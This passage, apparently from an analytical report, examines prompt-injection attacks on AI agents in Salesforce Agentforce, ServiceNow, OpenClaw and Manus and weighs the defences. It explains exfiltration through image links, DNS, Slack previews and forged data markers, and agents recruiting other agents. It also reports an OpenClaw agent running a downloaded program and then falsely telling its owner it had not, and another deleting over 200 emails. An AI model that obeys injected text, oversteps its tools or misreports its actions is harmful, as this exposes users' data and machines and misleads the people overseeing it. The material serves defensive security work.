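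In April 2026, a new company, Capsule Security, announced two flaws on the day of its public launch. One of them, PipeLeak, again used a public lead form to redirect an Agentforce agent, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the attack sent data to servers the attacker controlled.

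Capsule sells software that checks an agent's actions before they happen, so it had a commercial interest in publicising the flaw, but Salesforce did not dispute the finding. Claw Times, citing the technology publication VentureBeat, reported that Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for actions that involve email. This fix suggests that the attack used the agent's ability to send email to get data out. Trusted URLs, by then seven months old, would not have stopped that, because an email to an attacker's mailbox can carry stolen data in its text without a link.

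Confirmation is a sensible defence for outgoing email, because an employee can see the recipient and the text before anything is sent. It helps less when a company wants its agent to answer enquiries at night or by the hundred, with nobody there to approve each reply. Salesforce made confirmation the default, so customers can presumably turn it off. The phrase "specific scenario" also leaves open whether Salesforce had examined the agent's other tools for sending messages, one of which became a problem a few months later.

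The other flaw Capsule found, ShareLeak, affected Microsoft's agent-building tool, Copilot Studio, through SharePoint forms. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. The danger therefore arises wherever a product passes form entries to an agent with access to private records, whichever company makes the product.

### SalesBleed

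Zenity Labs reported another set of flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September under the name SalesBleed. Its researchers also used Web-to-Lead, but had to get past the defence that Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak.

Zenity submitted a lead containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent treated the instructions as part of its task. The task went to the General CRM subagent, which handled ordinary questions about customer records and had a tool called Query Records. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that this subagent could read the Accounts table as well as Leads in Zenity's test environment. Leads are potential customers, whereas accounts include companies the business already deals with. A stranger could therefore use an enquiry to get information about existing customers.

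In its instructions, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes the researchers' warning that they could have asked for anything the tool could reach. The attacker never logged in to Salesforce, and the employee did not have to click anything.

Trusted URLs should have removed the image address that carried the data, but Antipov explains that the check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences. Before software can compare an address with a list, it has to find the address in the text and work out which domain it names. The browser then reads the same text by its own rules. If the software and the browser interpret the text differently, the check may let through text that the browser treats as an instruction to contact a server. In ForcedLeak, the list had contained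 an entry that no longer belonged there, whereas the fault in SalesBleed was in the code that applied the list, so even an accurate list could be bypassed.

Poireault reports that the data left through DNS, the domain name system. Before a browser can request an image, DNS has to translate the image's domain name into a numerical address. The lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can read any stolen text contained in the name. Antipov instead describes an ordinary image request to the attacker's server. The two accounts are compatible, since a browser makes the lookup before the request. But a company that monitors only web requests could miss data that has already left in a lookup.

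According to Antipov, Agentforce could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content even though the request containing the data had already gone out. This message would do more harm than a plain failure, because an employee who reads it has no reason to report anything, and a company that counts such notices would record the theft as a blocked attack. SearchLeak exploited a similar timing flaw in Copilot.

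Slack gave attackers a second way to extract data. When a link appears in a message, Slack fetches the page behind it to show a preview. Zenity's researchers got the agent to produce a link containing CRM data, and Slack sent that data to their server as soon as the link appeared. Attackers can use link previews in the same way as images that load in a browser.

An attacker could exploit the last flaw without stealing anything. Agentforce had an action called Reply to a Slack Thread, part of a standard package, and could use it without asking the employee or clearly showing on whose behalf it was writing. An outsider's lead could therefore make the agent post phishing messages in a company's internal discussions, to trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Employees who have learned to be suspicious of email from strangers have much less reason to distrust a message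 from their employer's own agent in the middle of a conversation with colleagues.

Salesforce had made confirmation the default for email actions by April, but Zenity's report in June shows that a comparable action in Slack still lacked it. The two actions are separate tools in the software but give an attacker much the same power, and the fix for PipeLeak evidently covered only email.

Poireault says Salesforce fully fixed the bypass of Trusted URLs on 18 August, while Antipov and 三村 say the fix was confirmed on 19 August. Poireault treats this as the final repair, but the other two accounts include two more. Slack posts were properly labelled with their author from 20 August, and from 21 September a user had to confirm such posts. That last repair came sixteen weeks after Zenity's report. According to 三村, the flaws have no entry in the public CVE catalogue, and public sources mention no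 real attack that used them. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a victim would have seen either nothing unusual or a notice that the defence had worked.

### Why the injection still worked

The fixes to Agentforce described in these reports all take effect after the model has read the lead. They remove an address from the model's answer, require a person to confirm its message, or show who is posting. The visitor's description still enters the same prompt as the employee's request, so 三村 describes Trusted URLs as one layer among several, not as a way to prevent prompt injection.

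The allowlist was still worth having. Before September 2025, an attacker needed a lead form, five dollars and the knowledge that a domain had expired. Afterwards, Zenity had to find text that the checking code and the browser parsed differently, which takes more skill, and Salesforce could fix that flaw for every customer at once. An allowlist also blocks new kinds of attack, as long as they depend on an unlisted address that the code can detect.

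Redaction was weak in SalesBleed partly because it starts with everything the model wrote and removes the addresses it finds, so any it overlooks remain. It would be safer to treat the whole answer as plain text and have the software create a link or an image only after finding its address on the list. An address in an unfamiliar form would then appear as text that the browser ignores. Slack might still turn some plain text into links, so the same rule would have to apply to whatever the agent posts there. Companies would lose some freedom in how answers look, which seems acceptable for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

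Even with a faultless allowlist, an attacker could still use the email tool and the Slack action, and edit records. Salesforce has added confirmation to some of these actions and is moving towards scripted rules for agents, covered in a later section, which take some decisions away from the model. Limiting what the agent can access while it handles a lead would be a more direct measure. By a rule of thumb that David C repeats, an agent summarising a website visitor's enquiry should not have a general tool for querying accounts that the visitor is not allowed to see.

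Applying the rule strictly would make the agent less useful. A salesperson may well want to know whether a new lead works for an existing customer, and the agent has to check the accounts to find out. But a program could do that check by comparing the company name on the form with the names on file and returning yes or no, without showing the model any deal sizes or contact addresses. An attacker could still use an injected instruction to learn whether a particular company is a customer, but not to extract the whole table.

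## ServiceNow: a support ticket that directs several agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. An employee with a faulty laptop, for example, files a ticket for support staff to handle. Agents in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, can sort, summarise and update these tickets. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed that an agent reading a ticket could bring in other agents, with stronger tools, to carry out an attacker's request.

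### Agent discovery

A feature called agent discovery lets a Now Assist agent that lacks a tool for its task call on another agent that has it. A component called the ReAct Engine manages the task and delegates parts of it. When the task requires another agent, a second component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. The two agents do not have to belong to the same workflow.

AppOmni lists three conditions for discovery, all of which ServiceNow's default settings met. The language model has to support discovery, and both available models did. The agents have to be in the same team, and ServiceNow groups them automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which happens by default when someone publishes it.

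Discovery can weaken permission scoping. An injection that reaches one agent could normally use only that agent's tools, but with discovery it may be able to use every tool in the team. An administrator who reviews the agents one at a time could approve a ticket reader that cannot change anything and a record editor that no outsider can address, yet together the two could let an outsider's text change records. Meta's Rule of Two therefore has to apply to the whole team.

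### The ticket test

Costello deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents read incident tickets to categorise them. Another, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in any table of tasks, including tickets. He also set up an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained an instruction to copy the contents of someone else's ticket into his own, using other agents if necessary.

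When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, the agents did what the description asked. The ordinary user could then open his own ticket and read the text that ServiceNow's access rules had kept from him.

Unlike the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, this theft needed no link, image or outside server. The data moved from one record to another within the same database, so neither a URL allowlist nor a monitor of outgoing traffic would have caught it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents out where the customer's system allowed it.

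The recruited agents used the administrator's permissions. By default, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles of whoever invoked it. The access rules worked as written. They checked whether the administrator could read the second ticket, which she could, but not who had written the request. This is the confused deputy problem that David C describes, except that here one agent can pass the attacker's request to another.

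The handover also makes the attacker's request harder to recognise. The first agent reads it as part of the ticket's content (*M*ₜ in Wu and colleagues' notation), but the second receives it as a task from another agent, in place of the user's instruction (*I*). Marking the ticket's description as data helps the second agent only if the label is passed on with the task. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* describes another route, the short-term memory that, by default, agents share within a conversation and store as a summary. A summary can easily keep a request but omit that it came from a stranger's ticket. A later section covers the rules some companies write for handoffs between agents.

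Costello chose the agents and the channel himself, and he gives no success rate. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, classifies his finding as risk research, not as an incident. But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, and the two agents he names came with the product, so ordinary customers could very likely have had the same setup.

### Was the injection filter blocking anything?

AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. The protection is part of Now Assist Guardian, an injection classifier built on a small language model. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* says the company trained it on techniques such as role playing, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions, and warns that it may miss some attempts. Costello's ticket presented the copying as something the agent had to do first, without telling it to abandon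 its job, so the request looks more like an ordinary work instruction.

The test does not establish that the classifier missed the ticket. According to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, in July 2025 Guardian detected and logged attacks, and blocking them was a separate option. AppOmni does not say which setting it used, so Guardian may have detected and logged the injection without stopping the agents.

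ServiceNow's documentation is inconsistent about the current default. One edition of the instructions, dated March 2026, lists the default as blocking and logging, with a medium severity threshold. The Guardian overview of the same date still describes blocking as optional and advises customers to study their logs before turning it on. A company would have to check its own settings to know which applies.

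Even blocking might not have prevented the harm in Costello's test, which came from a changed record. ServiceNow describes blocking as replacing the AI's response with an error message. Guardian would also have to stop the tool call that changes the record.

### A feature or a flaw

Costello demonstrated the problem to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his article. The team replied that the system was working as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. ServiceNow then updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, crediting AppOmni. The feature was still on by default in early 2026.

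ServiceNow can reasonably defend this design, because the product is meant to let specialised agents share larger tasks, and customers can change all the settings involved. The Hacker News (2025) lists the recommended settings, which include separate teams and human supervision of powerful agents. But customers can take responsibility only for settings they know about, and AppOmni found that agents often end up in the same team without users realising it.

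Costello wants discovery to be off until a customer turns it on. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the issue, since it launched AgentGuard, a product against such attacks, in November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025). But the demand is not simply self-serving, because a safer default would leave customers with less need of that product. The change would also be easy to accommodate. Companies that want agents to recruit each other would have to change a setting, and the rest would no longer be exposed to a risk they had never chosen.

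ServiceNow has since made a related default stricter. On newly activated systems, nobody can invoke an agent until an administrator specifies who may. Customers upgrading from older releases have to opt in. The stricter default would not have stopped the ticket attack, because the person who invoked the first agent was authorized to do so.

### Can anything short of a human fix it?

Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix would be to "put a human in the loop", and admitted that this would undercut the automation. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode, in which a person reviews each of a tool's actions before it happens. Costello gives a stronger argument for it in his own article, where he reports that the attacks succeed only when the tools run fully autonomously. An administrator who has asked for a ticket's category and then has to approve copying another person's ticket into that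 ticket has a good chance of noticing the attack.

The article also recommends separate teams, each containing only the agents needed for one task. If the agents in the ticket test had been separated this way, the categorising agent could not have recruited the Record Management agent. AppOmni concedes that an injection could still use whatever tools the team had. A team that legitimately reads and edits tickets would still be exposed to much the same attack.

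ServiceNow added another control in December 2025, the month after AppOmni's finding became public. It is called role masking, and Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes it as a required setting for agents that run as a dynamic user. The builder of an agent lists the roles it may use, and the agent gets only those that the invoking user also holds. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that the limits apply in sequence, first to the workflow and then to the agent. The roles left to the agent are

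*R* = *R*(user) ∩ *M*(workflow) ∩ *M*(agent),

where each *M* is a list of permitted roles. Suppose an administrator holds roles for tickets, user accounts and finance. If the workflow's list allows tickets and accounts, and the agent's list allows tickets and finance, the agent can use only the role for tickets. Tools accumulate across a team, but masks can only take roles away.

A narrow mask should stop an agent from making someone an administrator, whatever instructions the ticket contained, because the agent would lack the required role. The mask would probably not have stopped the copying, because an agent that handles the support queue needs a role that can read tickets, and that role may well cover both the attacker's ticket and the other employee's. The mask also starts from the roles of the person who invoked the agent. Under the rule of thumb that David C repeats, it should start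 from the roles of the person who wrote the ticket, who could not read the other employee's ticket.

Some customers may avoid masks by choosing an "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles. This can be safer if it has few roles. But ServiceNow also recommends an AI user for agents that need higher privileges than the person invoking them, and ServiceNow applies no mask to such an agent. An injection could then reach data that the employee using the agent is not allowed to see.

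Restricting the agent's tools would limit an attack more tightly. An agent that categorises tickets only needs to change one field of one ticket. Ordinary code could take the ticket's number from the employee's request, give the agent only that ticket, and accept only a category from a fixed list. Injected text could then make the agent choose the wrong category but not copy anything, and nobody would have to approve each ticket. Costello's claim is therefore too strong for agents with narrow jobs. It is more convincing for an agent that manages records generally, because code cannot easily tell which of the agent's many possible edits the user wanted.

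### BodySnatcher

In October 2025, Costello found a second flaw, in how ServiceNow identified people who talked to its agents from outside. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. An attacker needed only the email address of someone at the target company and a key that was the same for every customer, and could exploit the flaw without a ticket or an account.

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside services such as Slack, so employees can ask for help without logging in to ServiceNow. Each outside service presents a secret key to show that it is genuine. To identify which employee is writing, ServiceNow can automatically link the outside user to an employee's account.

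When ServiceNow extended these connections to AI agents, it shipped the new ones with the same key on every customer's system. The new connections also linked users to accounts automatically, using only an email address. Anyone who knew the key could give an administrator's address and be treated as that administrator, without a password or the second login step that many companies require.

AppOmni considered this a fairly small risk on its own. An attacker could send support staff a misleading message in a colleague's name but would not see the reply. The agents made it serious, because Costello found an internal route by which a message could start any active agent the impersonated user was entitled to run, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel. He used the Record Management agent to create an account and make it an administrator, then logged in to it. When describing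 the ticket test, AppOmni had said this agent was limited to task tables, but in its account of BodySnatcher it said the agent's tool could create records in any table.

As in SearchLeak, the attacker's request arrives as the user's own instruction, so defences against injection don't stop it. Even a perfect injection classifier would let it through, because the request seems to come from a genuine administrator and creating accounts is part of an administrator's job. ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* calls Guardian "a runtime layer, not an access layer" and says it operates independently of identity and access settings.

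The approval gate failed too, which weakens Costello's claim about human supervision. The tool that created records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. But ServiceNow accepted the answer from the same conversation, so the impersonator could give the approval himself, even without seeing the requests for it. A request for approval only helps against an impostor if it reaches the real employee by a separate route, such as a prompt on her phone. AppOmni's main recommendation, a second login step when ServiceNow links an outside user to an account, is similar and would have stopped the attack before any agent became involved.

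Limits on the agent could still have reduced the damage. A record manager with no access to user accounts could not have created an administrator, no matter who appeared to be asking. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the vulnerability. It scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, the same score Microsoft gave EchoLeak.

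ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it. The company replaced the keys and removed the Record Management agent from customers' systems. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. The US agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" two days after the flaw's record was published in January 2026. AppOmni warns that the fix covers only ServiceNow's own connections and agents, and that customers may have built others with the same weaknesses.

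## OpenClaw and Manus: personal assistants attacked by email

The agents in the last three sections worked for companies, where an administrator decides what an agent may do. People who connect an agent to their own mail make those decisions themselves, often by accepting the default settings. OpenClaw is open-source software for such personal assistants. Users install it on a computer or a rented server, connect it to a language model such as Claude, and give it tools to read mail, fetch web pages and run commands on the machine. Manus is a commercial agent that runs on its provider's servers and can connect to Gmail. According to a Menlo report quoted in TechRadar's October 2026 article *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email.

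Two tests of OpenClaw in early 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the first, about 2,000 people emailed one installation to try to make it reveal a secret, and all failed. In the second, one researcher using the same model wrote an email that got the agent to run an attacker's program.

### The hackmyclaw challenge

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval, an OpenClaw user, published the email address of an assistant named Fiu. The assistant could read a file called secrets.env, and the first person to extract the file's contents by email would win a prize. Sponsors raised the prize to $1,000, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026). The rules allowed any language, encoding or trick, but banned direct attacks on the server.

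The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Its only special protection was about fifteen lines of prompt rules, which Irarrázaval (2026) describes as "nothing fancy" in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. The rules barred the agent from ever revealing, quoting or paraphrasing the file. They also barred it from running commands, changing its own files or sending data elsewhere because of something in an email.

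Another instruction told the agent not to reply without its owner's approval, but no code enforced this, and the agent had a working tool for sending email. The agent therefore had all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and only the model's behaviour protected the file from the senders.

The challenge reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and within three days 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that the assistant eventually received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people and never leaked the secret. Senders invented emergencies and compliance audits, posed as an OpenClaw administrator, or wrote in French, Spanish and Italian. One person sent twenty variations in four minutes.

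Plain commands to ignore the rules failed immediately. Irarrázaval says fake support tickets and requests from supposed authorities "got closer", but he does not explain how he judged this.

The systems around the model did less well. Google suspended the account after thousands of incoming messages and the agent's rapid requests to Gmail triggered its fraud detection. Irarrázaval needed three days to recover the account. He also paid more than $500 for the model to read the emails, or roughly eight cents each. Neither problem required defeating the prompt rules. An attacker who cannot steal anything from an assistant could still run up its owner's bill and, if the owner had connected a main email account, might cause them to lose access to it for days.

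The agent's behaviour also changed during the challenge. At around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval restarted it several times. When someone congratulated the agent on the challenge's success, it answered that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

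Part of the cause was that the agent processed emails in batches. It checked the mailbox every hour at first, and later every three hours, and read the new messages together in one prompt. If a batch began with obvious attacks, the agent became more suspicious of everything after them, so a subtle attack that might have worked alone could fail. Irarrázaval later changed the set-up so that the agent processed each email in a fresh context.

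### What zero leaks in 6,000 emails can prove

Suppose that every email had the same chance *p* of extracting the secret, and that the result of one email had no effect on the next. The probability that all 6,000 fail is then (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6000) ≈ 3/6000 = 0.05%.

On these assumptions, the results rule out a success rate much above one in 2,000. That is low for a single inbox, but at that rate an attacker who sent one such email to each of 100,000 similar assistants would expect about fifty to leak.

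But the attempts were far from independent. Twenty variations sent by one person in four minutes probably share an idea, and an agent that rejects the first is likely to reject the others. Counting 2,000 people instead of 6,000 emails raises the bound to about 0.15%. Batching makes the attempts even less independent. An agent that checks its mail once an hour checks it 72 times in three days, so the first 4,000 emails arrived in at most about 72 batches. If each batch counts as one trial, zero leaks in 72 trials is compatible with a success rate of up to 4% per batch. That figure is too high, because the emails in a batch were not identical and the agent read each of the later emails in a fresh context. The 0.05% bound is too low because it treats every email as independent, and the published totals do not show where the right figure falls between the two.

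The calculation also describes only the average email from these participants. If most of them copied familiar tricks, the result is good evidence about those tricks but weak evidence about what a specialist could do. Participants also had almost no chance to improve, because the agent normally replied only if an attack worked and the public log did not show how it had handled a message. Most of Fiu's attackers sent their best guess and heard nothing, unlike the adaptive attackers in the study by Nasr et al. Irarrázaval recognised this limit, and he considers a patient attacker with twenty exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends twenty variations at once.

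The agent's job was also easier because the rules named the one file that everyone wanted, so any email that mentioned it was suspect. An agent in a sales or support inbox faces harder choices. A request to change a delivery address can come from a customer or a thief, and the agent has to accept the genuine ones. The challenge did not measure how many genuine requests its agent would have refused, but the agent's response to the congratulations suggests that an assistant in this state would handle ordinary mail badly.

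Irarrázaval first concluded that simple instructions had been enough, but he also thought the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded. The test used one model and one set of rules, so it cannot separate their effects. Rules like these are only text in the agent's context and can drop out of it, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that this happened when an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of a Meta director's emails.

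By June, Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection than before the challenge, but he stressed that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to resist it. He suspects that smaller or less capable models would do worse. Willison (2026) agreed that such training seems to make attacks much harder. He would still not deploy an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts.

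### BrokenClaw: an email that leads to running code

A researcher who publishes as veganmosfet was already attempting more sophisticated attacks. Between February and June 2026, the researcher published seven reports on OpenClaw under the title BrokenClaw. The researcher tried to make the agent run a program chosen by the attacker. Such a program can do whatever the agent's user account can do, including reading files and saved passwords, so this is more serious than leaking one file. The researcher attacked test installations, and no outside user was a victim.

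OpenClaw's default settings did little to contain an attack. The first report, *BrokenClaw Part 1* (veganmosfet, 2026), explains that the agent has the same permissions as the person who installed it. Its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, is off unless the user turns it on. OpenClaw discloses this in its documentation and lists prompt injection itself as out of scope in its security policy. The researcher therefore presents the attack as a consequence of how the software works rather than a bug.

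OpenClaw uses data marking. Before the model sees an email, the software adds a notice that the text comes from an untrusted source and that the model should not obey commands in it. It also puts a marker at the beginning and end of the email. With this marking, both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 detected most injections very reliably. The February attack still worked on both models, with a different email for each. The user didn't have to do anything, because OpenClaw passed new mail to the agent automatically.

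The marking failed because the software and the model identified the end of the email differently. OpenClaw's code removed forged closing markers from incoming mail only if they matched the exact wording. The model accepted a rough imitation and treated the text after it as a message from the user. SalesBleed exploited a similar mismatch between Salesforce's filter and the browser. A programmer can correct a filter to match a browser because browsers follow fixed rules, but nobody can list every imitation that a language model might accept.

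OpenClaw's developers then gave each pair of markers a random identifier that an outsider could not guess. The attack still worked. Code could have checked the identifier strictly, but the developers left the check to the model, which did not detect that the forged marker lacked the identifier.

*BrokenClaw Part 3*, veganmosfet's report from early March, ruled out one possible explanation for this failure. In February, OpenClaw had delivered emails in messages with the "user" role, which models are supposed to give more weight than tool output, and the researcher had asked the developers to change this. The new test used a separate email tool instead, with OpenClaw version 2026.3.2 and Opus 4.6, and the attack worked again.

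The owner asked for a summary of new emails. One of them contained a puzzle, which the agent started to solve without asking the owner. The puzzle led to a web page, and the page led to a program that the agent downloaded and ran without reading. OpenClaw had put its security notice on the web page, with an explicit instruction not to execute commands found there, but the agent followed the page's commands anyway. It then inspected the program, recognised it as malicious, and wrongly told the owner that it had not run it.

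*BrokenClaw Part 4* (veganmosfet, 2026), a second report in March, used the same model with OpenClaw version 2026.3.24 and started the attack from a web page instead of an email. Every page the agent fetched with OpenClaw's web tool carried the notice, and the model ignored it every time. The researcher thinks models become less careful after several tool calls, so an attacker needs a chain of steps that gradually draws the agent away from its original task. The logs fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the tests did not compare long chains with otherwise identical short ones.

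Newer models were still vulnerable. In May, *BrokenClaw Part 6* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 ran untrusted code after reading either an email or a web page. Opus 4.7 did so after reading a web page, and the report does not include an email attack on that model.

The June report, *BrokenClaw Part 7* (veganmosfet, 2026), is the most useful for comparison because it counts the attempts. The researcher tested Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw version 2026.6.1 ten times, clearing the agent's memory and earlier conversations each time. Each test again started with a request to summarise new emails. The attacker's program ran in eight of the ten tests. In the other two, the agent found the malicious part and refused to run it.

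Two gaps in the agent's checks explain why it usually did not refuse. OpenClaw added its notice to pages fetched with its own web tool, but not to text downloaded with an ordinary command, and during the attack the agent switched from the web tool to such a command. The agent also inspected only the beginning of the downloaded program, which was harmless. The developers could close the first gap by labelling all outside text. The March results suggest this would not be enough, because the model ignored the notice then.

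Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, by the standard exact method. The researcher who ran the test also designed the attack, and the earlier reports describe successes but omit how often the attack failed. But the researcher published some of the agent's conversation logs, and the result recurred over four months and with models from two companies. The reports are good evidence that a skilled attacker could make OpenClaw run code through email, but much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work on an installation the attacker didn't know.

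### Why one crowd failed and one researcher succeeded

The choice of model does not explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 protected the file in the challenge but ran the attacker's program in the March tests. Predicting the outcome of an attack therefore requires details of the attacker and the agent's set-up, not just the maker's published scores for resistance to injection, which the next section covers.

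Feedback probably matters most. The BrokenClaw researcher had a private copy of OpenClaw and could read the agent's tool calls and some of its reasoning, change the wording and try again. The researcher learned this way that Opus 4.6 readily decodes text and solves riddles, and based the attack on that. In the challenge, attackers got no response, whether they were a few words from success or had no chance. A real attacker can prepare in private as the researcher did and send the victim's agent only the final email, because OpenClaw is free to download and anyone can buy access to the models.

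The requests also took a different form. To win the prize, an email eventually had to make the agent disclose a secret named in its rules. The BrokenClaw attacks began with what looked like a puzzle in a friendly message, and the dangerous step came only after several harmless ones. By then, the agent had fetched pages and decoded text, and the program appeared to be the next part of the same task. An injection classifier that examined only the original email would have found no dangerous command.

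The owner's instructions may have helped in the challenge too. They included a rule against running code from emails, whereas the BrokenClaw tests relied on the notice that OpenClaw adds to outside text. Nobody has reported sending a BrokenClaw email to Fiu, so it is unclear whether a rule in the agent's own instructions would have stopped the attack when the notice did not. Fiu also had reason to expect attacks, because it had read hundreds of them and recorded that they were part of an exercise. The BrokenClaw agent started most runs with only an ordinary request for a summary.

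Zero successes in 6,000 and eight in ten can also both be accurate if good attacks are rare but usually work. Suppose that only one in 100,000 of the emails such a crowd might write is a good attack, and that a good attack works 80% of the time. A random set of 6,000 emails would then contain no good attack about 94% of the time, but a researcher who has found one by experiment can send it repeatedly. Irarrázaval's result shows how rarely people found a working attack, and the June result shows how often a known one worked. Someone deciding whether to connect an assistant to a mailbox needs both figures, because a working attack can spread quickly once anyone publishes or sells it.

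### Manus: the warning came after the code had run

Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, found a related problem in Manus. Its researchers connected Manus to Gmail and sent an email containing hidden instructions. Manus identified the instructions as malicious and told the user so, TechRadar reports, so the defence seemed at first to have worked.

The researchers found that Manus had begun to follow the injected instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it because the action looked dangerous. The injection had redirected the model, and only the later check had prevented harm. This raised the question of what Manus would do if the check did not detect the danger in time.

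The researchers tried disguising the instructions in several ways, but only an unusual encoding of JavaScript, a programming language used in web pages, worked. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to show the user what the email said, but the method it chose ran the text as a program. Manus warned the user only after the code had finished running.

This mistake can turn permission to read email into permission to run programs, because the agent uses a tool that executes code to interpret what it reads. An owner might approve email access without much thought, since it normally sounds safer than permission to run programs. A check that looks for dangerous intentions may also miss the change, because decoding a strange message is a reasonable part of summarising it.

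Salt Labs tested the attack with a harmless code statement and got the expected output. This proves that text from an email could run as code in Manus's server environment, but not that the code could have reached the user's mailbox, another customer's data or anything else outside that environment. The possible damage depends on what the environment contained and whether it could connect to other servers, and TechRadar's account covers neither.

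The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. They say the issue "has since been resolved". TechRadar doesn't describe the fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it blocks only one encoding or stops Manus from executing email content in general. If it blocks only one, an attacker could look for another. TechRadar expects that other techniques would work as well.

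Salt sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need controls on what agents do as well as filters on what they read. But the order of events in its test supports that conclusion. A company may count an attack as detected in its statistics even if the filter recognised it only after the code had run, too late to prevent it.

### Detection and prevention

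To prevent an action, a check must run after the model requests a tool call and before the framework executes it, and the framework must wait for the result. OpenClaw adds its notices earlier, when text enters the prompt, and relies on the model to act on them. A warning in the agent's answer reaches the owner too late to stop the action.

In the Opus 4.8 test described in the veganmosfet report, the agent recognised the malicious program in two runs and never started it. In one of the eight successful attacks, it recognised the program only after starting it, then shut it down. That owner would still not have been safe, because a program needs very little time to copy a password file or install something that survives the shutdown, and stopping it cannot recover data it has already sent.

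A late warning still has some value if it is true. An owner who knows that a program has run can disconnect the machine, change passwords and look for other damage. If the agent has only moved an email to the wrong folder, the owner can move it back. But in the March test the agent falsely claimed that it had not executed the program, and an owner who believed this would have left the attacker in control of the machine. A false message like this is worse than none, as was Agentforce's notice that it had blocked content when the data had already gone.

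Owners should therefore not rely on the model's account of what it did. The framework executes every tool call, so it can keep an exact record and send the warning itself. In March, a short notice that a program from the internet ran at 9:14 would have been more useful than the agent's confident explanation. To protect the record, the framework would have to store it where neither the agent nor any program it starts can change it.

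Preventing these attacks requires limiting the agent's tools, and an agent that summarises mail does not need to run commands. OpenClaw lets users sandbox the sessions that handle incoming mail and block tools there, which stopped the first BrokenClaw attack from carrying out its instructions. These restrictions reduce the risk, but an update by veganmosfet warns that an attacker can defeat them too. How well they work depends on whether anything outside the sandbox later trusts its output. By default, OpenClaw's isolated session sends its summary back to the main one.

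A similar but firmer defence could have protected Fiu's file. An assistant does not need a file of credentials to read and summarise strangers' emails, so the operating system could have denied the mail-reading process access to it. Even an email that completely misled the model could not then have made that process disclose the file. Fiu's prompt instructed the model to leave the file alone, and senders tested whether it would with more than 6,000 emails. An access rule would have given stronger assurance than those instructions, even before any emails arrived.

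Requiring the owner to approve each command could also prevent an attack, provided that the owner understands what they are approving. A request to run a downloaded file does not show what is in the file, and an owner who glances at the first lines would make the same mistake as Opus 4.8. A simpler safeguard is code that refuses to run any program downloaded from the internet during a session in which the agent read outside mail. Microsoft's FIDES research similarly tracks where information came from. The safeguard would block some legitimate work, such as installing a tool that a colleague recommended by email, which the owner would have to do separately.

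Many people install OpenClaw because it can run commands and connect different services, so they may not accept these limits. The March report by veganmosfet quotes the security company Aikido's remark that such an agent is "only useful when it's dangerous". That is too sweeping for mail, because an assistant can save time by sorting and summarising messages without being able to run programs, but it is closer to the truth for a general assistant that has to do whatever its owner asks. The owner could use one agent for mail and another for commands, but would have to stop the first from passing tasks to the second. Otherwise, instructions in an email could pass from one agent to the other, as those in Costello's ticket did in ServiceNow.

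## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report about agents connected to mail

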